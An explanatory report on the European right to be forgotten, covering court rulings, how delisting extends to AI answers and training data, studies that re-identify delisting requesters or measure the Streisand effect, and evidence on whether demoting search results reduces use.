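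The order also covered Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law with its own search function. Srivastava reported in *Right to be forgotten* that the site had to restrict searches by name for these records but could keep them available by case number, citation, court or date. A lawyer with the citation can still open a judgment, but a landlord with only the person's name cannot find it there. This restores some of the practical obscurity the records would have had in a courthouse filing room. Indian Kanoon's appeal was still undecided on 30 September 2026.

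That day, two judges of the same court clarified that the de-indexing directions do not apply to Meta's platforms, such as Facebook. Meta had already taken down the URLs named in the case and argued that Facebook is not a search engine. The other parties did not object. But Facebook users can search the site for a name, so a new post about one of the judgments could still turn up there.

### Rival search engines, site searches and archives

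Google's decision to delist a page does not bind Bing, Brave or any other search engine. Each company is responsible for its own results, so the requester has to apply to each one. A searcher can get around Google's delisting just by typing the same name into a search engine that still lists the page.

A delisting also doesn't affect a website's own search box. Bertram and colleagues point out that most directory sites let visitors search for a person directly, so people can still find an address or telephone number that Google has delisted. To prevent this, requesters would have to ask the directory itself. On social networks, privacy settings can do more than delisting because they also cover searches within the site. These settings work best for material a person posted, and less well when someone else mentions that person or tags them in a photo.

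Google judges each URL separately, so delisting a newspaper article does not delist a copy saved on an archive site such as archive.is. Between January 2016 and May 2019, Google received requests to delist 3,441 archive.is URLs and delisted 30.0% of them.

### How publishers can hide a page from every search engine

Publishers can close several of these gaps at once with a robots.txt file or a noindex code. Both apply to every query in every country if the search engine respects them, as the major ones generally do. To find the page, a searcher would then need its address, a link from another page or the website's own search box.

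Bertram and colleagues found that publishers sometimes use this power on pages that people have asked Google to delist. On one popular Italian news site, robots.txt blocked roughly 20% of the URLs in such requests. These included pages that Google had refused to delist because they were in the public interest. The blocking removed them from all Google results, not just those for the person's name. The researchers could not tell whether the site blocked the pages because of a legal order or an internal decision.

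Legal pressure on Italian publishers is one possible explanation. *Biancardi v. Italy* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned the editor of an online newspaper that had reported on a fight and stabbing in a restaurant. In September 2010, the restaurant's owner asked for the article to be removed. The editor deindexed it only in May 2011, after the owner had sued, and the Italian courts ordered the editor to pay damages for the delay.

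This court, based in Strasbourg, is separate from the CJEU. It hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the editor argued that Italy had violated his freedom of expression by holding him liable. The court disagreed, accepting that publishers as well as search engines can have a duty to make an article harder to find. It considered how long the article had stayed easily accessible, how sensitive the information was and how severe the penalty was. The Italian courts had not punished the editor for publishing the article or required him to delete it.

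*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) allowed a greater intrusion into a newspaper's archive. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* reported on a drunk-driving crash in which a doctor had killed two people and injured three. The doctor served his sentence and was formally rehabilitated in 2006. Two years later the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. The Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the doctor's name with the letter X in the online version. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber upheld the order by 12 votes to 5.

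Anonymizing a page keeps a search for the person's name from finding it on any search engine, in any country, or on the newspaper's own website. It does not affect copies on other sites or the newspaper printed in 1994. To identify the driver from *Le Soir*'s report, a reader would have to find one of those copies.

Publishers object that an archive is a historical record and that courts should not make them alter it to suit the people in it. They also fear that even modest penalties will discourage reporting. The Strasbourg court recognised this danger in its 2012 *Axel Springer* judgment, which concerned articles in the German newspaper *Bild* about a television actor's arrest for possessing cocaine. The court found that even the lenient sanctions imposed by the German courts could have a chilling effect, and that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression (Kulk and Zuiderveen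 Borgesius, 2018, *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*).

Under the convention, privacy and freedom of expression deserve equal respect, so neither automatically prevails. In *Hurbain* the court started from the principle that press archives should remain intact. It required publishers to check old articles only after someone made a request, and it told national courts to consider, among other things, how much time had passed and whether the article still had public value. In both *Hurbain* and *Axel Springer* the person had broken the law, but *Bild* was reporting the recent arrest of a well-known actor, while *Le Soir* was still naming a private individual in connection with a crash from many years before.

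These limits answer part of the objection. A small newspaper still has to judge each request and risks damages if it wrongly refuses one, while readers are unlikely to notice if it wrongly agrees. The easiest and safest policy may therefore be to hide whatever anyone complains about. The blocking on the Italian news site is consistent with this, though it does not prove that the site acted out of fear of being sued.

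### AI Overviews and chatbots

AI-generated answers can reveal what a delisted page contains without linking to it. Google places summaries called AI Overviews above some of its ordinary results, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Google does not explain on its delisting pages whether a delisting also applies to these features. It lists Google Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News as services the process covers. AI Overviews appear within Google Search, so the process may cover them, but Google does not name AI Overviews, AI Mode or its chatbot Gemini.

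The EU's regulators have not settled the question in their guidance for search engines either. In its June 2026 checklist, the EDPB tells companies to remove a URL from the results for a name, but an AI answer can use a page's contents without listing its URL.

There is a good argument for applying delisting to AI answers. The court in *Google Spain* was concerned about the profile a searcher can build from a list of links, and an AI answer to "Who is John Smith?" already contains that profile. If Google must leave an old debt notice out of the links, it would make little sense to let Google describe the debt in a paragraph above them. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, because the court was not considering AI answers in 2014.

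Canada's regulator has asked a court to order the removal of the disputed links and, "if necessary", of AI Mode text containing the same results. A ruling on the AI Mode text would address whether the right to delisting extends to what Google's AI writes about a person.

A German court has held Google liable for claims made in an AI Overview, according to *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026). This liability is separate from delisting, which can apply even to accurate information on a lawful page, but it gives Google another reason to be careful about what its AI writes about people.

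*AI Right to Be Forgotten* (van Lynden, 2026) explains how chatbots from other companies can get a delisted story. A chatbot may run a live search through an index such as Google's, Bing's or Brave's, use an index its own company has built, or rely on what the model learned during training. A delisting affects only live searches through the search engine that granted it. Willem van Lynden has a commercial interest in the subject because his Dutch firm, MediaMaze, files delisting requests for clients.

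A search delisting can matter a great deal for AI assistants, because the major ones now draw on the Google, Bing and Brave indexes, either directly or through other services (van Lynden, 2026, *Right to Be Forgotten*). But a chatbot's live search may not always trigger the delisting. Google applies it to searches for the person's name from certain locations, and a chatbot may leave out the name when it rephrases a question, or search from a server outside Europe. How often this happens would depend on how each company has connected its chatbot to the search engine.

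For the other two routes, the person has to go to the AI company. Van Lynden argues that the GDPR makes AI companies, like search engines, responsible for the personal data their systems collect, store or generate. By his account, as of November 2026, OpenAI had a dedicated procedure for people who wanted ChatGPT to stop repeating information about them, while Google had none for AI Mode or Gemini. He also says AI companies often require requesters to open an account and miss the GDPR's one-month deadline for replying. These complaints are based on his firm's experience, not a systematic survey.

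Publishers have gained a control separate from delisting. In June 2026 the UK's competition authority ordered Google to let websites opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, and Google plans to offer the option worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The setting also covers AI Mode, according to *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026). A newspaper could use it to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers while leaving them in the ordinary results, but the people named in those articles cannot use it.

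### Facts a model learned in training

Information that a model learned in training is the hardest to remove. A model doesn't have a separate entry for each page, as a search index does, so a company can't just leave one out. Training spreads the information across a very large number of weights, and the model uses the same weights to answer unrelated questions.

An AI company can respond in three main ways. It can filter the output, so that the chatbot refuses to discuss the person or leaves out the disputed claim. It can try to make the model unlearn the information by adjusting its weights, but this can damage other knowledge, and the information may resurface when someone asks in a different way. Or it can retrain the model without the page in its training data, which is the most thorough remedy but far too expensive to repeat for every request.

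Filtering is the closest of these to delisting, because the information stays in the system and the company only stops people from reaching it by asking about the person. But filtering can be less precise than delisting, which can hide one page and leave the others. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about that person.

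Regulators can demand more than a filter. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data or even the model itself. They would have to consider whether the order was proportionate, and one old debt notice would be a weak reason to delete a model used by millions of people.

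A filter also works only where the company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model has deliberately published its weights for download, so people can run their own copies without the company's filter. The developer can train a corrected version but cannot make people replace the copies they already have.

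## Can delisted pages be found again, and does hiding them draw attention?

A delisted page disappears from searches for one person's name but still appears in other searches. Anyone who already knows the page can compare the two sets of results to work out that Google has delisted it and for whom. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) used this method on British and Spanish news articles, and also checked whether the people concerned attracted more attention after news organisations publicised the delistings.

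### Lists of delisted articles

Google at first told website owners which of their pages it had delisted, and some British journalists objected publicly. In July 2014 the BBC's economics editor, Robert Peston, complained that Google had "killed this example of my journalism" by delisting a 2007 blog post about a former chairman of the bank Merrill Lynch, according to *Google 'forgets' stories on BBC, UK newspaper sites*. By June 2015 the BBC was keeping a public list of its delisted pages. In a blog post announcing the list, quoted by PBS, the BBC called it "a contribution to public policy".

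Xue and colleagues collected all 283 delisted links that four British outlets had republished by December 2015. The BBC had republished 167, the *Telegraph* 75, the *Daily Mail* 37 and the *Guardian* 4. Many of the articles were about violent crime, drugs, murder, financial misconduct or sexual assault.

Google did not tell the outlets who had made the requests. HuffPost UK reported that the BBC had warned readers that a request "may not have come from the obvious subject of a story". An article about a trial may name the defendant, a witness and a lawyer, and any of them could have asked Google to delist it.

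### How the researchers identified requesters

Xue and colleagues searched Google's British site for each name in an article together with the article's headline. A headline is so specific that the article should appear at or near the top of the results. If it was missing, they concluded that Google had delisted it for that name at that person's request. The articles contained 2.1 names on average, so most needed only a few searches.

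The researchers identified 80 people behind 103 of the 283 links. When they repeated the searches on google.com, which then still showed links that Google had delisted in Europe, every missing article reappeared. They classed only 14 of the 80 people as celebrities and did not publish any of the names.

The method failed for the other 180 articles, probably because the requester's name was not in the text. For example, a victim's relative might want to delist an article that never mentions them. The researchers also tried the names of companies and of people who had commented on the articles, but found no more requesters.

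The same test can also clear someone of suspicion. In *Plot to hack newspaper among more than 30 BBC, Mail and Telegraph*, Turvill reported in 2014 that searching for one man's name together with the name of a newspaper put a delisted BBC story about him at the top of the results. Either Google was then hiding the story only from searches for his name alone, or someone else had requested the delisting.

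### How they found unpublished delistings

The outlets had already revealed which of their articles Google had delisted. Xue and colleagues then used the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* to test whether an outsider could discover delistings that nobody had published.

1. They searched the newspaper's website for 37 Spanish words related to crime and investigations, and collected 85,123 articles.
2. Software extracted the names of people from the articles, which produced 259,812 pairs of a name and an article.
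3. The researchers narrowed these down to the likeliest candidates. They dropped names that appeared in more than three articles, names with fewer than three parts and news from outside Spain. They kept only articles containing the Spanish words for "convicted", "proceedings" or "fraud". This left 4,164 articles and 6,410 pairs.
4. They searched Google's Spanish site for each remaining pair and looked for articles missing from the results.

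They identified two delisted articles and the people who had requested the delistings. Google listed both articles in manual searches for the headline alone, but not in searches that included the requester's name.

The researchers conjectured from these results that someone with enough resources could expose 30 to 40% of delisted media links across the EU. They had identified the requester for a similar share of British articles, 36%. Keith Ross, who led the project, told The New York Times that someone with an undergraduate degree in computer science could do the same (*Researchers Uncover a Flaw in Europe’s Tough Privacy Rules*, 2016).

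The conjecture is much less certain than the result for the British articles. The researchers found one delisting for about every 3,200 searches in the experiment, and checking all the *El Mundo* pairs would have taken 40 times as many searches. Google limits how fast a computer can send automated queries. The researchers thought an attacker could get around this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but did not try it. The British share may not hold in countries such as Germany, where newspapers more often leave out people's names.

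Delisted social media pages would be harder to expose because the attacker first needs a collection of pages to check. A newspaper's archive is small enough to download, but Facebook had over 1.65 billion active users in 2016 and only about 13,000 delisted links. News articles made up roughly 75,000 of the 1.5 million URLs people had asked Google to delist by then. The method therefore threatened a small share of delistings, though these included many of the most sensitive.

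### Who delisting keeps out

Xue and colleagues also searched google.com for each of the 80 names, without a headline, to see how far down the results the delisted link appeared.

| Position of the link on google.com | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 37 |
| 11 to 20 | 7 |
| 21 to 50 | 9 |
| 51 to 200 | 1 |
| Beyond 200 | 26 |

The researchers presented these figures as evidence of how easily Europeans could rediscover a link by switching to google.com. The figures also give a rough idea of how much each delisting achieved. Thirty-seven people had a link among the first ten results, where an employer searching for their name would probably have seen it before the delisting. Another 26 had a link beyond the 200th result, which few people searching for the name alone would have reached even without the delisting.

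When the researchers added the headline to the search, all 26 of these links appeared in the first ten results. Delisting therefore protects a person mainly from searchers who know only that person's name.

### What has changed since 2016

Google could prevent the comparison by deindexing the article, which would hide it from every search. Xue and colleagues expected many people to see this as a strong form of censorship. In their example, an article reports that two people were arrested for sexual assault, and one is later acquitted. Deindexing would hide the article from searches for either person and for the case. Someone who had downloaded the newspaper's archive might still suspect a delisting because the article never appeared in any search.

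Google has not taken this step. Its *Transparency Report* still describes delisting as limited to searches related to a person's name, so the weakness remains. Google now delists by the searcher's location, so Europeans can no longer check their findings simply by opening google.com, but the method never depended on that check. In July 2016, Columbia Journalism Review's *A loophole in the Right to Be Forgotten* reported that nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, so it is unclear how well the method would work on Google today.

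Xue and colleagues supported the right to be forgotten and thought Google's process was fair, but they strongly recommended that Google stop telling website owners which pages it had delisted. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) ordered Google to stop because a site owner who knew about a delisting could move the page to a new address, which Google would then show in searches for the person's name. The order took effect in December 2023, after Sweden's supreme administrative court refused Google permission to appeal. Google then applied the change worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

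The change makes lists like the BBC's harder to compile, but it also makes mistaken removals harder to correct. *Fortune* (2014) quoted Google telling regulators that information from website owners had led it to reinstate some results it had removed.

A determined publisher may be able to find out which of its pages Google has delisted. A newspaper already has its own articles and the names in them, so it could search Google for each name and headline to see which articles are missing. It would have to get past Google's limits on automated queries, and it would miss people who requested delisting but aren't named in the articles.

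### Measuring the Streisand effect

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide information draws more attention to it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over a picture of her house on a website about coastal erosion. The lawsuit led many more people to look at the picture.

To test for this effect, Xue and colleagues compared the attention each of the 80 people received in the two months before and the two months after an outlet republished the delisted link. They counted tweets containing the person's full name and used Google Trends, which shows how the relative number of searches for a term changes over time.

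They called the result the "gain". If B is the average daily attention before republication and A is the average afterwards, then:

- gain = A / B, if attention rose
- gain = −B / A, if attention fell

A gain of 4 means attention quadrupled, and a gain of −3 means it fell to a third. If nobody searched for or tweeted about a person in the first period but somebody did in the second, the gain is infinite.

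| | Google searches | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| People with data | 22 | 44 |
| Attention rose | 10 | 20 |
| of these, from zero | 3 | 10 |
| Attention fell | 12 | 24 |
| of these, to zero | 4 | 6 |
| Average gain where attention rose | 1.69 | 9.31 |
| Average gain where attention fell | −1.35 | −2.34 |
| Largest gain | 3.08 | 31.48 |
| Largest fall | −2.76 | −6.18 |

The averages can include only people who received some attention in both periods.

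Slightly more people lost attention than gained it on both measures, about what chance would produce if republication had no effect. Xue and colleagues concluded that the Streisand effect was not general among these requesters. But the rises were larger than the falls, especially on Twitter. Two people who had received almost no attention before republication then had peaks in both searches and tweets. The researchers thought these might be real Streisand effects, but could not rule out random noise.

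The samples were small, and Google Trends had no data for 58 of the 80 people, most likely because too few people searched for them. A large surge in searches for any of the 58 is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. When a person's baseline is close to zero, a few tweets can produce a huge gain, and some of those tweets may be about someone else with the same name. The researchers also excluded two people from the Twitter figures because there were too many tweets about them to collect.

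The study also measured the effect of republishing links after Google had delisted them. Measuring the effect of delisting itself would require comparing people whose links Google had delisted with similar people whose links it had kept. Republication should draw more attention than a delisting nobody knows about, so it is reassuring that most people whose links were republished saw no increase. But the outlets published only the links, and Xue and colleagues expected a much stronger effect if the outlets had also named the requesters.

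### Why famous failures are misleading

Costeja's delisting request is the best-known example of one that backfired. He won his case, but it made his debt far better known than the newspaper notices had. By 2016, his name was on thousands of websites because of the case.

The family of Seán Quinn, an Irish businessman and former billionaire, attracted similar attention in 2021. Google had delisted dozens of articles about the family's court battles and lavish lifestyle, including a wedding with a €100,000 cake. O'Dell (2021) describes how the *Irish Independent* revealed the delistings and linked to 11 of its articles that the family wanted forgotten. The *Irish Times* published its own list, and later coverage reported that 74 of its items had been delisted.

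Reports like these also create new pages that can appear in searches for the person's name. The person must then ask Google to delist those too, and the publicity may have given Google a stronger reason to refuse.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also publishes the notices it receives about delisted pages. Search Engine Watch's *Wikimedia Blames ‘Right to Be Forgotten’ for Missing Links* reported that the notices covered more than 50 links by August 2014. Moody, in *Why Wikipedia Is Worried About Global 'Right To Be Forgotten' Delistings*, pointed out that readers can guess from the articles who made the requests and are bound to wonder why. Some guesses will be wrong, since an article may mention many people.

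These cases show that a delisting can backfire, but not how often. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* (Bradshaw, 2020) observes that most articles on the subject reuse the same ten or so examples. People hear about attempts to hide information that fail spectacularly, but rarely about those that work. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin) likewise points out that studying only the failures leaves no control group.

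By February 2025, Google had received about 1.7 million delisting requests. Even a thousand cases as notorious as Costeja's would be only about one in 1,700 requests. The famous cases are also unusual in ways that make publicity more likely. Bradshaw argued that people pay attention to censorship because conflict is interesting, the attempt suggests that the information is worth having, and censorship offends them. Costeja took one of the world's largest companies to court and set a precedent, and the Quinns were already famous. Most requesters are private individuals whose completed forms the public never sees.

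Attention can also fade quickly. In September 2022 the infrastructure company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, from attacks that overload websites. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold, then fell sharply within days, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). Costeja's fame has lasted much longer because lawyers and journalists still cite his case.

But a backlash can hurt someone without reaching the national news. Bradshaw describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The lawsuit got little attention elsewhere, but news of it spread widely among divers, whose opinion mattered most to the company. Someone who wants an old conviction delisted may care most about neighbours and local employers. If a few dozen of them learned of the request and looked up the article, the harm could be serious,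 even though their searches might not show up in Google Trends.

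## Does making information harder to find in search reduce its use?

No published study appears to have measured how many people read a page before and after Google delisted it, though a small or obscure one may exist. Evidence on how well delisting works therefore has to come from studies of other obstacles, such as moving pirate sites down the search results or warning people about what they are searching for.

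The *Oxford Mail*, a British local newspaper, released before-and-after readership figures in 2014 for its report of a man's shoplifting conviction. Someone had asked Google to delist the report, and the newspaper published a story about the removal. *Publishers rebel against Google's hidden results* quotes the assistant editor, Jason Collie, as saying that the original report had been read just 28 times before that story and more than 13,000 times since. The increase followed the newspaper's publicity, so it doesn't measure the effect of delisting. The low initial count does suggest that a delisting may affect few readers, although a single reading by an employer might have mattered a great deal to the man.

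Other research on delisting has measured different things. Xue and colleagues counted searches for people's names and tweets about them, but these counts don't show how many people opened an article. In *Right to Be Delisted?*, Lloyd and Umbach (2025) surveyed more than 20,000 people about their attitudes to delisting information of public interest.

### The data a direct study would need

Delisting is certain to end one kind of visit, because nobody can click on a link that Google no longer shows them. Researchers would have to find out how many of a page's readers used to arrive by searching for the name on Google, and how many of those people now reach the page another way. They would need:

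- the date of each delisting and the name it covers
- the number of visits to the page in the months before and after, with a breakdown of where the visitors came from
- the search terms and countries behind the visits from Google, to separate searches for the name from other searches
- the position of the link in the results for the name before the delisting
- the same figures for similar pages that stayed in the results

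The comparison pages are necessary because old news loses readers anyway. Suppose an article's monthly visits fell from 40 to 10 after Google delisted it. If visits to similar articles that stayed listed fell from 40 to 20 over the same period, the delisting would account for only 10 of the 30 lost visits.

To test whether delisting reduces a page's use, a study could compare pages that Google delisted in January with pages it delisted in June. Both groups met Google's criteria, so use of the June pages before they were delisted could show what would have happened to the January pages without a delisting. Pages that Google refused to delist would make a poor comparison, since Google often refuses because the public has more interest in them.

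Getting the data would be harder than designing the study. Google knows what people searched for and which results they clicked, while the publisher knows how many people reached the page by other routes. *The Right to be Forgotten*, a data project, asked media outlets across Europe about their delisted articles. Some outlets did not know that Google had notified them, and others had kept no records or would not share them. Google has since stopped telling publishers which pages it delists, so a full study would now need its cooperation. Google could release combined figures for thousands of pages without identifying the requesters.

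### How position affects clicks

People click more often on links near the top of search results. Search engines try to put the most relevant pages there, so click counts alone cannot show how much position itself matters. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, cite an eye-tracking experiment by Pan and colleagues (2007) that helps to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. College students strongly favoured higher-ranked links even when the descriptions of those pages were less relevant to their task. They seem to have trusted Google's ranking over their own judgement of the results.

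However, a fall in clicks may exaggerate the fall in use. Sivan and colleagues also describe 2011 research on search advertising in which fewer people clicked on advertisements lower down the page, but those who did were more likely to buy something if they had used a specific search term. Moving a link down may therefore mainly deter people with only a mild interest in it. Hartzog and Selinger expected delisting to have much the same effect.

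### An experiment with pirated films

Sivan and colleagues tested whether changing search results could change what people used. They built a search engine and recruited Americans from a survey company's panel. Each participant chose a film to watch from a list of 50 and used the search engine to look for a copy. Participants received a $20 prepaid card and could keep the film and any money left over. After trying the search engine, they could go directly to any website they already had in mind.

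The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the results:

- The normal version showed the first 100 results from a major search engine, ten to a page.
- The legal version put legal sellers or rental services in the top three places on every page, and replaced all the pirate links on the first page with legal ones.
- The pirate version did the reverse.

Participants were assigned at random, so people who preferred pirated films were about equally likely to see any of the three versions. A second experiment recruited people aged 18 to 25 who were in college or had at least two years of college. It added two milder versions, which changed only the top three results on the first page. The table shows how many people said they had obtained the film legally.

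| Version of the results | General panel | Ages 18 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48 of 60 (80.0%) | 26 of 42 (61.9%) |
| Legal links promoted, mild | Not tested | 37 of 49 (75.5%) |
| Legal links promoted, full | 67 of 71 (94.4%) | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Pirate links promoted, mild | Not tested | 21 of 44 (47.7%) |
| Pirate links promoted, full | 37 of 65 (56.9%) | 20 of 51 (39.2%) |

In the general panel, the share of people who pirated the film fell from 20% with normal results to 5.6% when the search engine promoted legal links. Among the younger participants, it fell from 38.1% to 8.3%. Pirate links were still available on later pages, so a little extra effort was enough to deter most would-be pirates. The milder changes had effects in the expected direction, but the groups were too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

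Sivan and colleagues found that people were more likely to obtain a film legally when the search engine promoted legal links, even if their first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy, for example because it included "download", "full movie" or the name of a pirate site. In the general panel, 4 of 12 such people obtained the film legally with normal results, compared with 15 of 17 when legal links were promoted. In the younger group, the figures were 0 of 13 and 10 of 14. Technology blogs had predicted that lowering the rank of pirate sites would not work, because anyone who wants a free film will click through a few more pages to find one. Those in the general panel who seemed to want a pirated copy did search more when legal links came first, about 4.1 times on average instead of 2.5, which suggests that some of them looked for one before giving up.

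These groups are very small, and typing "download" is weak evidence that someone is determined to pirate. The researchers also identified habitual pirates, defined as people who had obtained at least two films from torrents or other free sources in the previous year. In the general panel, 5 of 8 habitual pirates chose a legal source with normal results and 10 of 12 did so with legal links promoted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence was stronger in the younger group, where the figures were 10 of 23 and 12 of 16.

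The $20 card is a more serious limitation. People who bought the film paid about $10 on average, which the card covered. Sivan and colleagues argue that the card affected every group equally and so cannot explain the differences between them. But people with $20 to spend might accept a legal copy after a brief search for a pirated one, when they might have searched longer if they were spending their own money.

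A third experiment did not use the card. The researchers paid 666 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, $1.50 each to find a film and name the source they would have used. Promoting legal links raised the share who named a legal source from 79.0% to 94.5%, almost the same change as in the general panel. But participants did not have to obtain the film, so choosing a legal source cost them nothing. None of the three experiments tested what people would do with their own money.

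The third experiment also tested a label reading "This webpage may contain infringing materials" beside pirate links. Unlike moving the links, adding the label had no detectable effect on people's choices. Among people whose searches suggested they wanted a pirated copy, 53% chose a legal source without the label and 48% with it.

The researchers could see what participants did on their search engine but relied on a questionnaire to learn where participants obtained the film, and some may have hidden pirating it. Of the 632 people in the general panel who saw the task, only 196 finished everything and entered the analysis, although dropout rates were similar in all three groups. The research centre received funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wants search engines to do more about piracy. The researchers say the association had no control over their work.

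Delisting differs from this experiment in two ways, one that could make it less effective and one that could make it more effective. Someone who couldn't find a pirated film could buy the same film legally, but there is no authorised copy of an old conviction report to replace a delisted one, so a determined searcher has more reason to keep looking. But the participants all knew which film they wanted, while many people who search for a name don't know that the report exists and so won't look any further.

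### Google's demotion of pirate sites

Google has applied a similar measure to real searches since 2012, taking valid copyright complaints into account when ranking websites. After Google strengthened this demotion in 2014, a large torrent site, which helped people download files from one another, said its visits from search engines had halved within a week. In May 2016, Google found that demoted sites had lost an average of 89% of their visits from Google Search, according to TorrentFreak (2016), a news site about file sharing.

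A Google spokesperson later put the loss at about 90% and said the company had demoted 65,000 sites, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Downranks 65,000 Pirate Sites in Search Results*. Google repeated the 89% figure to the U.S. Copyright Office in February 2022, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Strengthens The Pirate (DMCA) Penalty Algorithm* (2022) reported.

These figures cover only visits from Google, so they do not mean that piracy fell by 90%. Google says that only a small fraction of people reach pirate sites through search engines. If 10% of a site's visits came from Google, losing 90% of those would reduce its total visits by 9%. Its other visitors might have bookmarked the site or followed a link from a forum.

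Some of the lost visits also went elsewhere. TorrentFreak reported that many pirate sites moved to new web addresses, partly to escape the demotion, and that smaller sites picked up searchers who would once have gone to the main ones. Google's figure is an average across demoted sites, so it excludes the visits their replacements gained.

Even if piracy fell, it would be hard to credit the demotion alone. Google (2018) said in *How Google Fights Piracy* that Spotify's success had led to significant drops in piracy in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands. Google also had a reason to present the demotion as effective, because the entertainment industry wanted it to remove pirate sites from its results entirely. The head of the British music industry group BPI said Google's 2016 report looked "a lot like 'greenwash'".

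### When AI answers appear above the links

Google's demotion figures have no comparison group, so studies of AI Overviews are better evidence of how changing the results page affects visits. An AI Overview pushes the links down, and it may also answer the searcher's question, leaving less reason to click.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies visits to Wikipedia from search engines. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The paper therefore compares visits to the same articles in different languages, using 499,927 articles that existed in both English and German and 530,873 that existed in both English and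 French.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much one group changed after an event, then removes the change that also occurred in a group the event did not affect. The average monthly visits per article from search engines show how this works for English and German:

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Later visits as a share of earlier visits |
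|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222.1 | 3,559.1 | 0.843 |
| German | 624.5 | 556.8 | 0.892 |

Visits to the English articles fell by about 16%, but visits to the German ones fell by about 11% even without AI Overviews. Whatever caused the German decline, such as the time of year, probably affected the English articles too. Dividing the share of visits the English articles kept (0.843) by the share the German ones kept (0.892) gives 0.945, so the English articles received about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. Comparing shares works better here than comparing the drops in visit counts, because the English articles were nearly seven times as popular.

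The researchers estimate that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia by 5.45% when compared with the German edition and 4.82% when compared with the French, which they translate into about 100 million lost visits a month. They assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI Overviews, visits to the different editions would have changed by the same proportion, but nobody can check this directly. If some other event in mid-2024 discouraged only English-speaking readers from visiting Wikipedia, the researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting loss to AI Overviews.

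Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false start date for AI Overviews, March 2024, before the real change, and found no significant effect, as they should have. But they had only five months of earlier data. They also calculated that the result would become uncertain if the trends had drifted apart by about 40% of the largest change in the gap seen in those five months for German, or about 35% for French, so a moderate drift would be enough. A comparison with Japanese Wikipedia produced a much larger fall of 16.5%, though its readers differ more from English Wikipedia's. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

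Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment, which does not need to assume parallel trends. They persuaded 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews for two weeks and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

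Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose extension had removed it. They left the results without clicking an outside link 72% of the time, compared with 54% for the other group. The two groups behaved almost identically in searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Seeing AI Overviews did not change how many searches people made. A June 2026 revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

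Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the top of the page. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.32 links with the AI Overview and 0.60 without it. When it appeared lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. The links in the first three positions lost the most clicks. This fits the earlier research on position. But Google chose where each AI Overview appeared, so the searches with one at the top may have been for questions that were easier to answer.

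The 38% fall in clicks is more consistent with Wikipedia's 5% fall than it looks, because Agarwal and Sen measured only searches in which Google produced an AI Overview. Their figures imply a fall of roughly 15% across all searches. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so a 15% fall in that traffic alone would reduce the site's total by about 6%. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since Google changed how often it showed AI Overviews between the two studies and Wikipedia is not a typical website.

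People rarely use the links inside an AI Overview in place of the regular search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

### Searches for child sexual abuse material

People who look for child sexual abuse material are a harder test, because many know they are breaking the law and search anyway. In July 2013, Britain's prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people finding the material through their search engines. That November, both companies announced they were removing it from their indexes, filtering the results of related searches and showing warnings.

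*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) used Google Trends to track English-language search terms strongly associated with such material from January 2011 to August 2014. These searches fell by 67% from July 2013, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady. The figure covers only Google searches, although Steel credits both companies with the drop.

Steel used Yandex, Russia's most popular search engine, as a comparison because it did not take similar measures. Searches for the same terms did not fall on Yandex, so a general loss of interest in the material is a less likely explanation for the drop on Google. They did not rise either, and Google is so much larger that even a small share of its lost searches would probably have been noticeable on Yandex. Most people who stopped searching for these terms on Google therefore do not seem to have switched to Yandex.

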